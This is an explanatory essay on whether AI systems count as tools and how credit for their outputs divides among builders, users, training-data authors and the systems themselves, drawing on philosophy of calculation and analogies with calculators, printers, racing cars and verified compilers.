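# Are AI systems tools, and who deserves credit for what they can do?

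## What does it mean to call an AI system a tool?

The AI systems now in everyday use are software that gets most of its behaviour from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. The best known are large language models, which take in and produce text, and the products companies build on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to draft letters and write computer code. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) reports that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

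When an AI system produces something good, people disagree about who deserves credit. Many say that the system is a tool, like a calculator or a printer, and that credit belongs to the humans who built or used it. Others reply that nobody wrote the system's abilities into it, so its designers' intentions cannot explain everything it produces.

A dispute in biology illustrates how many parties can claim credit for a discovery. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its new molecular biology laboratory had made its first discovery. There, Claude agents (copies of the model that work through a task in many steps) read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists run the experiments. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), 950 agents took 21 hours to find a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. One biologist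 replied in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters like this is often the easy part. According to The Irish Times's *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a scientist at the University of Copenhagen then said that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage.

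Cases like this have four candidates for credit. The builders are the people and the company that design and train the system. The user gives it a task and decides what to do with the result. In the biology case, the builder and the user were the same company. The training-data authors are the people whose writing, code, images or proofs were used to train the system. The fourth candidate is the system itself.

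### How engineers make a language model

Engineers start with an architecture, a plan for layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large network can have billions or trillions of weights, as Highfield notes in *How Science Works* (2026). The engineers decide how many weights there are and where they go, but not their final values. Before training, the values are typically random.

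Developers then gather training text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out material they do not want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to evidence that how developers curate training data greatly changes what a system can do and tends to do. It also notes that web-scale data is hard to curate.

The engineers then write a training objective, a formula that scores how well the model is doing. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the task is usually to predict the next piece of a text. Write *w* for all the weights together and *L*(*w*) for the average error of the predictions on a batch of text. In its simplest form, each step of training makes the change

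*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

where ∇*L*(*w*) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and *η* is a small step size that the engineers pick. In words: nudge every weight a little in whatever direction would have made the last predictions less wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, puts the length of this stage at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

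Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on examples they have selected, or use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Finally, engineers add other software around the model, such as filters, web access and a chat page.

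People design the architecture, the objective, the rules for choosing data, the standard for feedback and the training procedure. The procedure sets the weights, which account for most of the finished system's abilities. No engineer chose the weights individually, and the models' inner workings remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of the resulting abilities surprised the builders. Setting up a procedure and letting it run is still a way of making something, just as a baker makes bread without placing each bubble. But how a system is made does not by itself determine whether it is a tool.

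### Tools, artifacts, agents and collaborators

A tool is something a person uses for their own purpose, where the action counts as the user's. If Anna drives in a nail with a hammer, for example, driving in the nail is her action. Calling something a tool matters in arguments about credit because it implies that the action belongs to the user.

Being a tool is different from being an artifact, which is something people made on purpose. A statue is an artifact but normally not a tool, while a pebble that someone picks up to sharpen a knife is a tool that nobody made. Everyone agrees that AI systems are artifacts, but this does not show that they are tools.

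Jon Dron, in *Just a metatool?*, breaks the idea into five conditions, all of which a tool has to meet:

1. There is an object, which may be physical, digital or even a procedure.
2. Someone uses it, or designed it, for a purpose.
3. It can extend the capabilities of an actor, typically a human.
4. The actor can perform an organised action with it.
5. That action changes something other than the tool.

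Dron defines a tool, in short, as something an intelligent agent uses to do something to something else. By this definition, whether an object is a tool depends partly on how it is used. When someone writes on paper with a pen, the pen is a tool and the paper is not, but the same sheet becomes a tool when someone scoops up dirt with it.

The fourth condition determines whether AI systems count as tools. Dron argues that a dish sponge is a tool but a dishwasher is an appliance, because the machine organises the washing and the person only loads it. Similarly, a shepherd's commands are tools, but the sheepdog is not. Dron applies the same distinction to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The user's instruction, or prompt, is a tool, and the system that carries it out is a "metatool", something that uses tools to do what we ask. Stephen Downes doubts the general definition,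 asking whether elephants count as intelligent agents and whether pen and paper together might be a tool. He accepts, however, that the definition captures Dron's main point, which is that calling AI a tool exaggerates how much of the work is the user's own.

This is a good objection to calling AI systems tools, but a weaker one to the usual view that they deserve no credit. A dishwasher gets no credit for clean plates, even if it is not a tool. Showing that a language model is not a tool therefore doesn't settle whether it deserves credit.

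Something that is not a tool is not necessarily an agent. In philosophy, an agent is roughly something that acts on its own intentions and can answer for what it does. In *AI is not an agent*, a 2025 essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Anoush Margaryan requires an agent to have forethought, intention, and the capacity to regulate its own conduct and reflect on it. Dron agrees that current AI systems have no intentions of their own and act on those of their users.

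Engineers use the word "agent" more loosely than philosophers do. They mean a model, with some software around it, that pursues a goal over many steps, often a goal that a user has typed in. In this usage, the model itself uses tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a calculator as the simplest example. A product can be an agent in the engineers' sense without settling whether it is one in the philosophers' sense.

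Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that no current AI system qualifies as a collaborator, because collaboration requires two parties capable of similar intentional action or moral responsibility. They allow that a machine may have considerable independence in choosing means, but hold that its ends always come from a human, who need not be the person using it. For example, an employer who installs an AI "co-worker" has chosen its ends, and the employee working beside it may have quite different interests.

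### The tool view and the people who hold it

Margaryan argues against the historian Yuval Harari, who had told a television audience that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". She says people talk about AI as a competitor that displaces humans, as a collaborator, or as a tool. In her view, only the tool framing keeps the human as the one who acts, using the system to reach an outcome they want. She cites the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses and judging the results while computers did the routine work. Anthropic's laboratory fits that picture badly, because there the agents propose hypotheses and humans do the bench work. But humans chose the field and built the laboratory, so a defender of the tool view can say that humans still set the goals.

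The popular version is older. In December 2023, Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show* urged readers to stop saying that AI "did" or "made" anything and to picture a big puppet instead. It argued that AI had only the capabilities and goals that people gave it, and that talk of its independence made it easier for those people to dodge responsibility. The column also concedes that developers cannot always find the connections between what they intended and what the system does, which weakens the comparison, since a puppeteer can normally find the strings.

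Much of this writing is about blame. Dean Baker (2026), in *AI Didn't Steal the Mathematician's Work, Sam Altman Did*, makes the same argument about a dispute over a mathematical proof and blames whoever owns the AI. Extending this argument to credit takes a further step. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's crash without having driven badly, and gets no praise for the driver's skill on other days. A contribution in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* proposes linking the two by rule, so that whoever answers for a publication's faults also gets the credit for its merits. This proposal is about keeping humans accountable, and one could adopt it without believing that the accountable person did the admirable part.

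*An Agent or a Tool?* (Holtgrave, 2025) offers a philosophical defence of calling AI systems tools that bears on credit. Holtgrave grants that an AI system can be described as some weak kind of agent, but asks why anyone should describe it that way when a human agent is already involved. Suppose a painter buys a robot that paints on command. The results surprise the painter at first, but with practice the painter learns which commands give which results and comes to handle the robot like a brush. A gallery visitor without this knowledge insists that the robot made the picture, while the painter considers it plainly their own work. Holtgrave concludes that we see agency in a machine mainly when we do not know how to use it.

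One objection to calling an AI system a tool is that nobody understands how a neural network works inside. Holtgrave answers that photographers don't need to know the physics of a camera, only what it will do when they use it. Another objection is that AI outputs vary from one try to the next. The answer is that artists have long used chance on purpose, and someone who throws dice can intend a random result.

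This reasoning probably does not extend to the hardest cases. The painter owns the picture, in the relevant sense, because the painter has learned to predict roughly what the robot will do. Someone who types one request and gets back a proof of an open conjecture could not have predicted the argument nearly as well. The comparison with dice does not help much, because a person who throws a die knows all six faces beforehand.

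People who agree that AI is a tool disagree about who gets the credit. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Lance Fortnow accepts OpenAI as the sole named author of a proof that its unreleased model produced, but argues that the same model "becomes a tool when released". An outsider who used it to settle another problem, even with a single prompt, would not have to name OpenAI as a co-author. Release changes only who uses the model. The mathematician Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, draws a harsher conclusion from the premise that AI is a tool. In judging a paper as a human contribution, Guo would give nobody credit for the parts that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a human worked them out by hand, and would credit only what remains, such as choosing the problem or finding the decisive reformulation.

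### Four meanings of credit

Part of the trouble is that "credit" covers at least four things.

- **Causing a result.** A child who knocks over a pot of paint causes the stain on the canvas.
- **Being its author.** An author determines what the work says or shows. A ghostwriter can be the author of a memoir that carries someone else's name.
- **Deserving praise for it.** A dull novel has an author, and the author has earned little praise.
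- **Owning it.** An heir can own the copyright in a great novel without having written a line.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that the modern status of author identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame, and provides a basis for ownership rights. These functions mostly go together when the writer is human, but they can separate when AI is involved. Klenk reports that some philosophers now describe AI outputs as works without any author, though such a text would still have causes and might have an owner. Centre for AI in Education's *Who Gets Credit for the Idea in the Age of Generative AI?* (2026) points out that even among humans, authorship positions do not always reveal who supplied the idea behind a project.

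Credit in the strict sense is closest to deserving praise, because it recognizes that a good result is properly owed to someone. An argument that establishes one of the other three does not automatically establish this one. For example, the puppet column says that everything an AI program does starts with instructions and data from people. This is a claim about causes, and a teacher's lessons are also among the causes of what a pupil writes years later.

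### The argument from analogy

The comparison with familiar devices can now take the form of an argument:

1. An AI system is like device X (a calculator, a compiler, a car, a printer).
2. Credit for what device X produces belongs to humans.
3. The respects in which the AI system is like device X are the ones that decide who gets the credit.
4. Therefore credit for what the AI system produces belongs to humans.

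People usually leave premise 3 unstated, but the argument fails without it. A toaster and a hired cook both make toast on request, but we can't tell from that similarity who deserves credit for the toast.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends mostly on facts about the machines. A calculator has a specification, which defines the correct output for each input, so anyone can judge whether an answer is right. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, has one too. The relevant questions include whether a language model has anything similar, whether a machine can produce something its makers did not put in, and whether trained systems have abilities that nobody designed.

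Premise 2 is less secure than it looks because it is unclear what the device does and which humans the premise refers to. One could say that a calculator calculates, or that people calculate with it. The credit for a printed novel goes to the writer, who used the printer, while much of the credit for a fast car goes to its engineers. Two people who both accept premise 2 but have different devices in mind will therefore credit different humans.

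Premise 3 raises the questions of whether builders deserve credit for results they neither intended nor foresaw, and whether an AI system could deserve any. Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't settle how to divide the credit among builders, users and training-data authors. People applying copyright and patent law have had to make such decisions in practice, as have the mathematicians who dealt with the proofs of 2026.

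## Does a calculator calculate, or do we calculate with it?

People who compare AI systems to calculators usually assume that when someone keys in 25 × 20 and reads off 500, the person did the multiplication and the calculator was only the means. But we ordinarily say that calculators add and multiply, which suggests that the calculator did it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, philosophers argued about which description is correct.

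### The view that only people calculate

The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that computers do not do arithmetic at all. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) distinguishes what people do with instruments from what the instruments do themselves. For example, a person unlocks a door with a key, while the key only turns and pushes some pins. Dretske argues that a computer, similarly, only moves electrical impulses about, and that people do the arithmetic because they have assigned numbers to those impulses.

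Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explains how a machine could be right every time even if the numbers meant nothing to it. A formal system is a game in which someone moves tokens according to rules that refer only to the tokens' types and positions. Chess and school algebra are examples. A pupil can cancel the same term on both sides of an equation without thinking about what *x* stands for. Haugeland calls a computer an automatic formal system, like a chess set that plays by itself. If the designers choose the rules well, the moves will lead from true equations to true equations, though no move depends on what the symbols mean.

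In a 1985 paper, *Machines and the Mental*, Dretske explained what he thought machines lacked. According to Larry Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993), it was a causal link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. A person's word "dog" means dogs because seeing or hearing real dogs can prompt the person to use it. A programmer can store the fact that dogs are animals as a line of code, but no dog ever caused the computer to produce the symbol, so the code is about dogs only for the programmer.

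Philosophers say that a symbol has derived meaning when it means something only because people interpret it that way. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates this with the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester goes into a certain physical state, which we can read as "that was a US quarter". Suppose a company then installs the tester in Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same weight, size and metal. The tester works as before, but because people now use it to detect quarter-balboas, the same physical state means "that was a quarter-balboa", and a US quarter counts as a fake.

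Dretske and Dennett can agree about the coin tester but disagree about people. Dretske thinks human thoughts mean something whether or not anyone interprets them. Dennett thinks the rules for interpreting coin testers apply to us too, and that there is no deeper fact about what a person's thoughts mean. If Dennett is right, having only derived meaning can't disqualify the calculator from calculating, because it would disqualify us too.

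### Hauser's syllogism

Hauser argues against Dretske with a short syllogism about his own pocket calculator, which he calls Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Both premises look obvious, yet most people reject the conclusion. Hauser uses "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic and "thinking" to mean having at least one mental property, such as seeing, wanting or believing. He considers four features that real calculation might need and Cal might lack. He rejects any standard that, applied to people, implies that they don't think or that we could never tell whether they do.

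One objection is that calculation requires consciousness, so Cal can calculate only if there is something it is like to be Cal. Hauser replies that we can't observe consciousness in anyone but ourselves, yet we are sure that other people can add, so consciousness can't be the test we are using. This reply is weaker than it looks, because other people have brains and behaviour much like our own, which is some evidence that they are conscious, and a calculator has no such brain or behaviour.

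Hauser responds in much the same way to the complaint that computers lack autonomy because they "can only do what we tell them". If we know by introspection that we are free, each of us knows it only about ourselves, and without introspection it is hard to show that even we are free.

Hauser takes intentionality more seriously. This is the philosophers' word for being about something, and Dretske's argument concerns it. Hauser first replies that people born blind can use colour words. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear, and it would be absurd to say that most of them meant nothing to her. So meaning can't require much direct perception.

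Numbers are also a bad case for Dretske, because nobody can see or touch the number two. At most, he could require the ability to apply numerals to things by counting. But people cut off from all outside sensation could still count their breaths, or the times they carried a digit while adding. Hauser thinks Cal can do the same by counting key presses and repetitions of its own routines.

The remaining objection is that Cal lacks the unity of a mind, since it has one ability rather than many connected ones. Hauser imagines a laptop, Sparky, running a program that copies Cal's procedure exactly. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, merely because Sparky can also run other programs. Hauser adds that Cal's procedure need not resemble what people do in their heads, as long as a person could work through it by hand and would be calculating if they did.

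### Rapaport's weak and strong senses of thinking

The computer scientist William Rapaport replied to Hauser at a philosophy meeting in Chicago in 1991. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) contains both sides of the exchange.

Rapaport accepts that Cal calculates, because he thinks anything that carries out a procedure for arithmetic calculates. He disputes the step from calculating to thinking. In a weak sense, something thinks if it has at least one mental ability. Cal thinks in this sense, but Rapaport finds that no more surprising than saying that a thermostat has beliefs. In a strong sense, something thinks only if it has all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass the Turing test by holding a typed conversation as a person would. Cal doesn't think in this sense, because it has no general theory of arithmetic and can't set itself a problem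 or interpret its own answer.

Rapaport also repairs Hauser's answer to Dretske. He points out that an ordinary calculator can't count its key presses, but it does connect the numerals on its keys and display with internal states that function as numbers, and the × key with an internal operation. Rapaport admits that one could call those internal states just more numerals. If so, Dretske's complaint applies to them too.

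Rapaport considers how simple a calculator could be and still think, even weakly. He imagines one that can only add, then one that can only add 2 and 3. He also describes a "calculator" that he attributes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a piece of cardboard with 2 + 3 written on the front and the answer on the back. Rapaport is unsure where to draw the line, but suspects it falls between devices that carry out a procedure and things that only record results, such as the cardboard or a book of tables.

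Hauser answers that "thinks" does not have two senses. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Likewise, Hauser has more mental properties than his cat, but both think. The cat is also a problem for the strong sense, because it thinks but could not pass the Turing test. Hauser also denies that the weak conclusion is trivial, since Dretske and the philosopher John Searle reject even that.

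Hauser seems to be right about the word, because a difference of degree doesn't make a word ambiguous. But the degree may still matter for credit. Someone can agree that Cal has one mental ability and still believe that deserving credit requires many more.

### A calculating machine that nobody made

Dretske, Hauser and Rapaport all discuss machines that people built for a purpose. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a collection of notes from 1937 to 1944, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates, and instead imagines one that came into existence by accident. An animal walks over its keys, and the machine outputs the product of 25 and 20.

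The accidental machine behaves exactly like a shop-bought calculator, but nobody designed it to do anything. Saying that a machine was designed to multiply describes its history rather than what it does. A machine could multiply without having been designed to, and a badly built calculator was designed to multiply but doesn't. So anyone who thinks the shop-bought calculator multiplies needs some reason other than the difference in design to deny that the accidental machine does.

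Wittgenstein's own answer is that it depends on how people use the signs. He wrote that the signs of mathematics must also appear "in mufti", or civilian dress, as when someone counts chairs or adds up a bill. Without such uses, moving the signs around is only a game. This fits his wider view of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics*, he held that we invent mathematical systems and extend them by calculation and proof. By this standard, the accidental machine needs people who do something with its numerals, but it doesn't need a designer. Dennett says something similar about a coin tester that turns up in Panama by coincidence. Its state when it accepts its first coin there means nothing, but its later states have a meaning once somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work.

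Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, gives an account that would credit the machine with multiplying before anyone finds it. Cummins works with addition, but multiplication goes the same way. Let *g* be the function that takes a sequence of key presses *x* to a display, and let *I* be an interpretation that assigns numbers to key presses and displays. The machine multiplies if there is an *I* such that, for the inputs it can handle,

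*I*(*g*(*x*)) = the product of the two numbers in *I*(*x*)

If we read the keys as numbers and the display as a number, the number displayed is always the product of the two entered. This can be true even if nobody knows the right reading. Cummins imagines archaeologists who dig up an adding machine and can't at first tell how to enter a number or read a result. They have to discover which states stand for which numbers. Similarly, if a factory prints the wrong labels on the keys, we say the labels are wrong, which would make no sense if the labels determined what the keys stand for inside the machine.

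Interpretations are easy to invent, which is a problem for this account. With a contrived enough function, one could read each display of "5" as standing for Richard Nixon. Cummins excludes such readings, along with any in which the interpreter actually does the sum, but concedes that he has no general rule for doing so.

*Can Calculators Add?* (2021) raises a related puzzle. Let *N* be the largest number a certain calculator can handle, and let quus* be a function that matches addition for numbers below *N* and gives 5 when a number is above it. The calculator's behaviour fits addition and quus* equally well, so nothing determines which of them it performs. Appealing to the makers' intention that it add would not help with the accidental machine, because nobody intended anything by that machine. The essay raises the same problem for human brains, which also have a largest number they can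 handle, so the puzzle gives no reason to treat machines differently from people.

### Four ways to work out 25 × 20

A person might double 25 to get 50 and then multiply by ten.

A person using an abacus sets 25 on two columns of beads, adds another 25 to make 50, and moves everything one column to the left. The beads move only when someone moves them, so in Haugeland's terms, an abacus in use is a formal system that isn't automatic, like an ordinary chess set.

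When someone multiplies 25 by 20 on a pocket calculator, they only press keys. If the chip works in binary, it can multiply by 16 or by 4 by shifting the digits. Since 20 is 16 + 4, the chip can add 25 × 16 = 400 to 25 × 4 = 100 to get 500.

A language model may give 500 straight away, write out steps first, or pass the numbers to a separate calculator program. Its engineers did not write a multiplication procedure into the model itself, so any procedure it has came from training.

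None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so the last column of the table extends their reasoning to a new case.

| View | Person | Abacus | Pocket calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Calculates | The person calculates with it | The person calculates with it | The person calculates with it |
| Hauser | Calculates, and so thinks | The person calculates | Calculates, and so thinks | The same, if a person could calculate by following its procedure |
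| Rapaport | Calculates, and thinks in the strong sense | Perhaps the person and the abacus together calculate | Calculates, but thinks only in the weak sense | Calculates if it carries out a procedure; the strong sense depends on its other abilities |
| Cummins | Multiplies | Does not multiply by itself | Multiplies | Multiplies to the extent that its answers match the true products |
| Wittgenstein | Calculates, given uses for numbers outside mathematics | Part of the person's calculating | Calculates only as part of people's use of numbers | As for the calculator |

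Language models are the hardest case, partly because it is hard to know what goes on inside them. "25 × 20 = 500" is common enough in print that a model may be repeating it, which would make the model rather like Dijkstra's cardboard. But people know many products by heart too. A teacher can find out whether a pupil can multiply by setting problems the pupil is unlikely to have seen, and the same test works for a model.

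Hauser's standard gives an odd result for a person who works through the model's computations by hand, which is possible in principle. The person would certainly be doing arithmetic, but it would consist of an enormous number of multiplications involving the model's weights, and they might never realise that the question was about 25 and 20. It isn't clear that they would be calculating 25 × 20 in Hauser's sense.

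Cummins's account handles mistakes better because it allows a machine to match a function imperfectly. On this account, a model that gets short products right and some long ones wrong multiplies to a degree. Its errors need not be malfunctions. Haugeland points out that a chess program can follow its internal rules perfectly and still play badly. Similarly, a model can run exactly as its weights determine and still give a wrong product.

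A current model can also make up a word problem that calls for 25 × 20 and explain what the answer means. Rapaport cited Cal's inability to do such things as a reason to deny that it thinks in the strong sense. Dretske could reply that the explanation, like the digits, means something only to its readers.

### Who gets credit for the answer?

If Dretske is right that the person with the calculator does the multiplication, it still doesn't follow that they deserve credit for it. Rapaport describes someone who never learned to add but knows how to use a calculator. He says this person is adding when they press the keys, yet could truthfully say that they don't know how to add. A teacher testing multiplication would give no marks for an answer reached this way, because even if the pupil did the multiplication, the skill was not theirs.

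Even if Hauser is right that the calculator does the multiplication, we don't praise it, and it's not obvious that we should. Lynne Baker gives one reason for doubt in *Why Computers Can't Act*. She defines an agent as something that can form intentions, and argues that machines are not agents because forming intentions takes a first-person perspective, which they lack. If she is right, a calculator might calculate the way a stomach digests, without setting out to do so. Whether an AI system could ever deserve credit depends on more than whether it calculates.

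People who compare AI systems to calculators can accept that calculators calculate and still say that calculators deserve no credit. But they can't conclude that the user deserves credit from the claim that the calculator did no arithmetic. Even if that claim is true, the user may have shown no skill at arithmetic.

Derived meaning does not show that the user does the calculating either. People gave the digits 5 and 0 their meanings, but that did not determine which digits would appear on the display. This hardly matters for 25 × 20, because almost anyone could work out the answer. It matters more when a language model produces a proof that nobody had found. The symbols in the proof mean what mathematicians use them to mean, but everyone who had tried and failed to prove the theorem had the same conventions available.

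## Whom do the comparisons with compilers, cars and printers give the credit to?

People mostly agree that the credit for what printers, cars and compilers help to produce usually belongs to the user. This makes it hard to argue, by comparing an AI system to a printer, that the credit belongs to the company that built the system. Calculators are a less useful comparison because hardly anyone gets credit for working out 25 × 20.

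### Printers, trains and racing cars

When a novelist prints a manuscript, the novelist gets the credit for the novel. The printer company can take credit for the crisp letters but not for the plot, because the novelist had already picked every word. If AI systems were like printers in this respect, all the credit for a proof written by an AI system would go to whoever typed the request, and none to the company that made the system.

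But the person at the printer supplies the whole text, while someone who types ten words into a chatbot and gets back a ten-page story supplies only those ten words. A comparable printer would take a title and print a book, and it is not obvious that the person who thought of the title would get the credit.

In a 2026 discussion about naming AI systems as authors, the mathematician Michael Harris remarked that nobody had suggested he pay his fare directly to the train that took him from New York to Philadelphia, although the train did most of the work. He is right that doing most of the work doesn't entitle a train to anything. But a fare is a payment, which goes to the railway because the railway owns the train and pays the crew, and praise is given for different reasons. If anyone deserves praise for the train's speed, it is the engineers and the crew, not the passenger, who only chose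 where to go. So the train comparison, unlike the printer comparison, supports crediting the people who built the machine and run it.

Cars fall in between. Brey (2008), in *Extending Minds and Simulating Worlds*, distinguishes artifacts that replace a human ability from artifacts that enhance one. A car replaces the legs as a means of transport, while a telescope works with the eye. A racing driver gets no credit for running, but does get credit for steering, braking and overtaking well. By the same reasoning, someone who has an AI system write a program may deserve no credit for the coding but some for knowing what to ask for.

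Motor racing also officially credits both user and builder. According to Formula 1's *The beginner’s guide to the F1 Constructors’ Championship*, the sport has had a championship for drivers since 1950 and one for constructors, the teams that build the cars, since 1958. The same points count towards both, so giving points to the team takes none away from the driver. In 2023 the constructor AlphaTauri scored 25 points, 17 from Yuki Tsunoda, six from Daniel Ricciardo and two from Liam Lawson. The two titles don't always go to the same team. In 2021 Max Verstappen of Red Bull won the drivers' title and Mercedes won the constructors'.

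People still want to know how much is down to the car. van Kesteren and Bergkamp (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Formula One Race Results*, studied 160 races from 2014 to 2021. Each team enters two nearly identical cars, and drivers change teams, which makes it possible to separate the driver's skill from the car's quality. Their model treats performance as a sum:

performance = driver's skill + driver's form that season + team's advantage + team's form that season

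They found that the constructor explains about 88% of the variance in results. This figure measures how much the teams differ from one another compared with how much the drivers do, so it doesn't mean that drivers deserve 12% of the credit. If every driver were equally brilliant, the drivers would explain none of the variance, even though no car could finish a lap without one. They would explain nearly all of it if the cars were identical, even if they drove no better than they do now. Anyone who says that a model did 90% of the work on a paper also needs to explain what that number measures.

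### Why programmers get the credit for compiled programs

Most programmers never read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. They still get the credit for the program, rather than the compiler's developers, because a correct compiler preserves the meaning of what the programmer wrote.

CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, is a good example because its developers proved this about it and had a computer check the proof. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, explains what they proved. Let *S* be the programmer's source code and *M* the machine code, and write *S* ⇓ *B* when running *S* can produce the behaviour *B*. A behaviour is what an outsider can observe: the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs for ever or goes wrong, for example by dividing by zero. One might require the two programs to have exactly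 the same behaviours:

for every *B*, *S* ⇓ *B* if and only if *M* ⇓ *B*

Leroy considers this too strict. The rules of C let a compiler decide in which order to work out the parts of an expression, so the source code can have several permitted behaviours while the machine code has only one. A compiler may also remove a division by zero if the program never uses the result, and then a program that would have crashed no longer does. Leroy therefore weakens the condition:

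if *S* cannot go wrong, then for every *B*, *M* ⇓ *B* implies *S* ⇓ *B*

In other words, whatever the compiled program does, the source program allowed.

This is why the programmer can claim what the program does. The compiler settles a few things, but only within limits set by the programmer's text and the rules of C. When a good compiler makes a program fast, the people who wrote the compiler deserve some of the credit for the speed. The CompCert manual notes that observable behaviour does not include running time or memory use, and reports that code compiled with CompCert generally runs twice as fast as code from GCC, a widely used compiler, with GCC's optimisations switched off.

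Few compilers have been proved correct. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that all the major ones have bugs, and the CompCert manual cites a project that reported more than 325. Programmers who use these compilers still get the credit for their programs. The compiler doesn't have to be perfect for that, but the language does need rules that let people tell when the compiler has made a mistake.

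### "Sort the customer list"

A request to a language model is usually much less definite than a program. Suppose someone tells a coding model to "sort the customer list". The request leaves open at least these choices:

- which column to sort by, such as surname, date of last order or amount owed
- whether to go up or down
- how to order two customers called Smith
- whether "de Souza" belongs under D or S
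- where to put customers whose entry is blank
- whether to rearrange the original list or make a sorted copy
- whether to sort once or keep the list sorted as new customers arrive.

If each of the seven choices had only two possible answers, 2⁷ = 128 different programs would sort the customer list. Richter and Papadakis (2026) formalize this idea in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. For a task description *d*, *I*(*d*) is the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of *d*. The description is underspecified when *I*(*d*) contains programs that behave differently.

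The request allows all 128 programs, so the user can claim hardly any credit for the particular one that comes back just because the request allowed it.

The user may not care about some of these choices, and may care a lot about others without having said so. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, treat the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs. A formal version of the request allows all of these programs and usually others, which do what the request says but not what the user wanted. Their example is "create a file at /some/path", which doesn't mention the file's contents or owner. Their system, Astrogator, checks a model's code against a formal version of the request that the user can read and confirm. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and caught incorrect code in 92%.

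Leroy describes a similar arrangement for compilers. If every output of an unproved compiler has to pass a proved checker, the combination is as trustworthy as a proved compiler. Such a checker could make coding models much more reliable, but it would not make the user the author of the details, because it can reject programs outside *R* but doesn't determine which program inside *R* the user gets.

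A more detailed request makes the model's job more like a compiler's. If the user asks it to sort by surname from A to Z, break ties by customer number, put blanks at the end and save the result in a new file, the model has little left to decide. But an exact goal isn't always enough. "Prove Fermat's last theorem" defines success precisely but specifies none of the argument. Compiler writers have a practical procedure for turning source code into machine code, but nobody has one for turning theorems into proofs.

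### Who made the choices that the input left open?

These cases suggest that credit belongs to whoever made the choices the input left open. "Making a choice" here means settling on one of several possible results, with or without deliberation. The novelist leaves the printer no choice about the words. In a race, the driver decides when to brake and overtake, and the constructor has already decided how the car will respond. A user who gives a coding model a one-line request has settled very little of the program, and can't take credit for choices they neither made nor noticed.

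One objection is that a die can also settle what a person left open. If a composer rolls a die to pick each note, the die determines the tune, but nobody credits the die. So settling what was left open can't be enough to earn credit. The die has no tendency to pick notes that sound good together, and if the tune turns out well, that is luck.

A choice earns credit only if the process behind it responds to whatever would make the result good. Someone chasing unpaid bills needs a customer list sorted by amount owed, and someone printing name badges needs it sorted by surname. A process that responds to the purpose will sort the list differently for these two people. If a die roll decides the order, any given order is as likely for one person as for the other.

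Some evidence suggests that language models do better than dice at meeting requirements a prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice. They wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements and checked how often models met the rest. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The models did much better on format requirements (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in some circumstances (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. The study tested models like GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far behind the current ones.

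Giving the same answer every time would not show this kind of sensitivity. Richter and Papadakis gave three models deliberately vague versions of simple programming tasks and asked for each program ten times. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness, all ten programs behaved the same way in tests. One task, which was vague even in its original form, asked for the maximum of a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The models kept writing programs that returned the largest number, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number. Still, "the largest number" is a sensible reading of "maximum", perhaps more sensible than the author's.

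Even responding to the purpose is not enough to earn credit, since nobody credits a thermostat for responding to the temperature of a room. When a model makes a good choice, the credit may belong to someone else. Yang and colleagues suspect that models meet common formatting requirements because developers trained them to, in which case the developers made those choices in advance. The test is therefore better at ruling out the user than at identifying who deserves the credit.

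### Are language models the new compilers?

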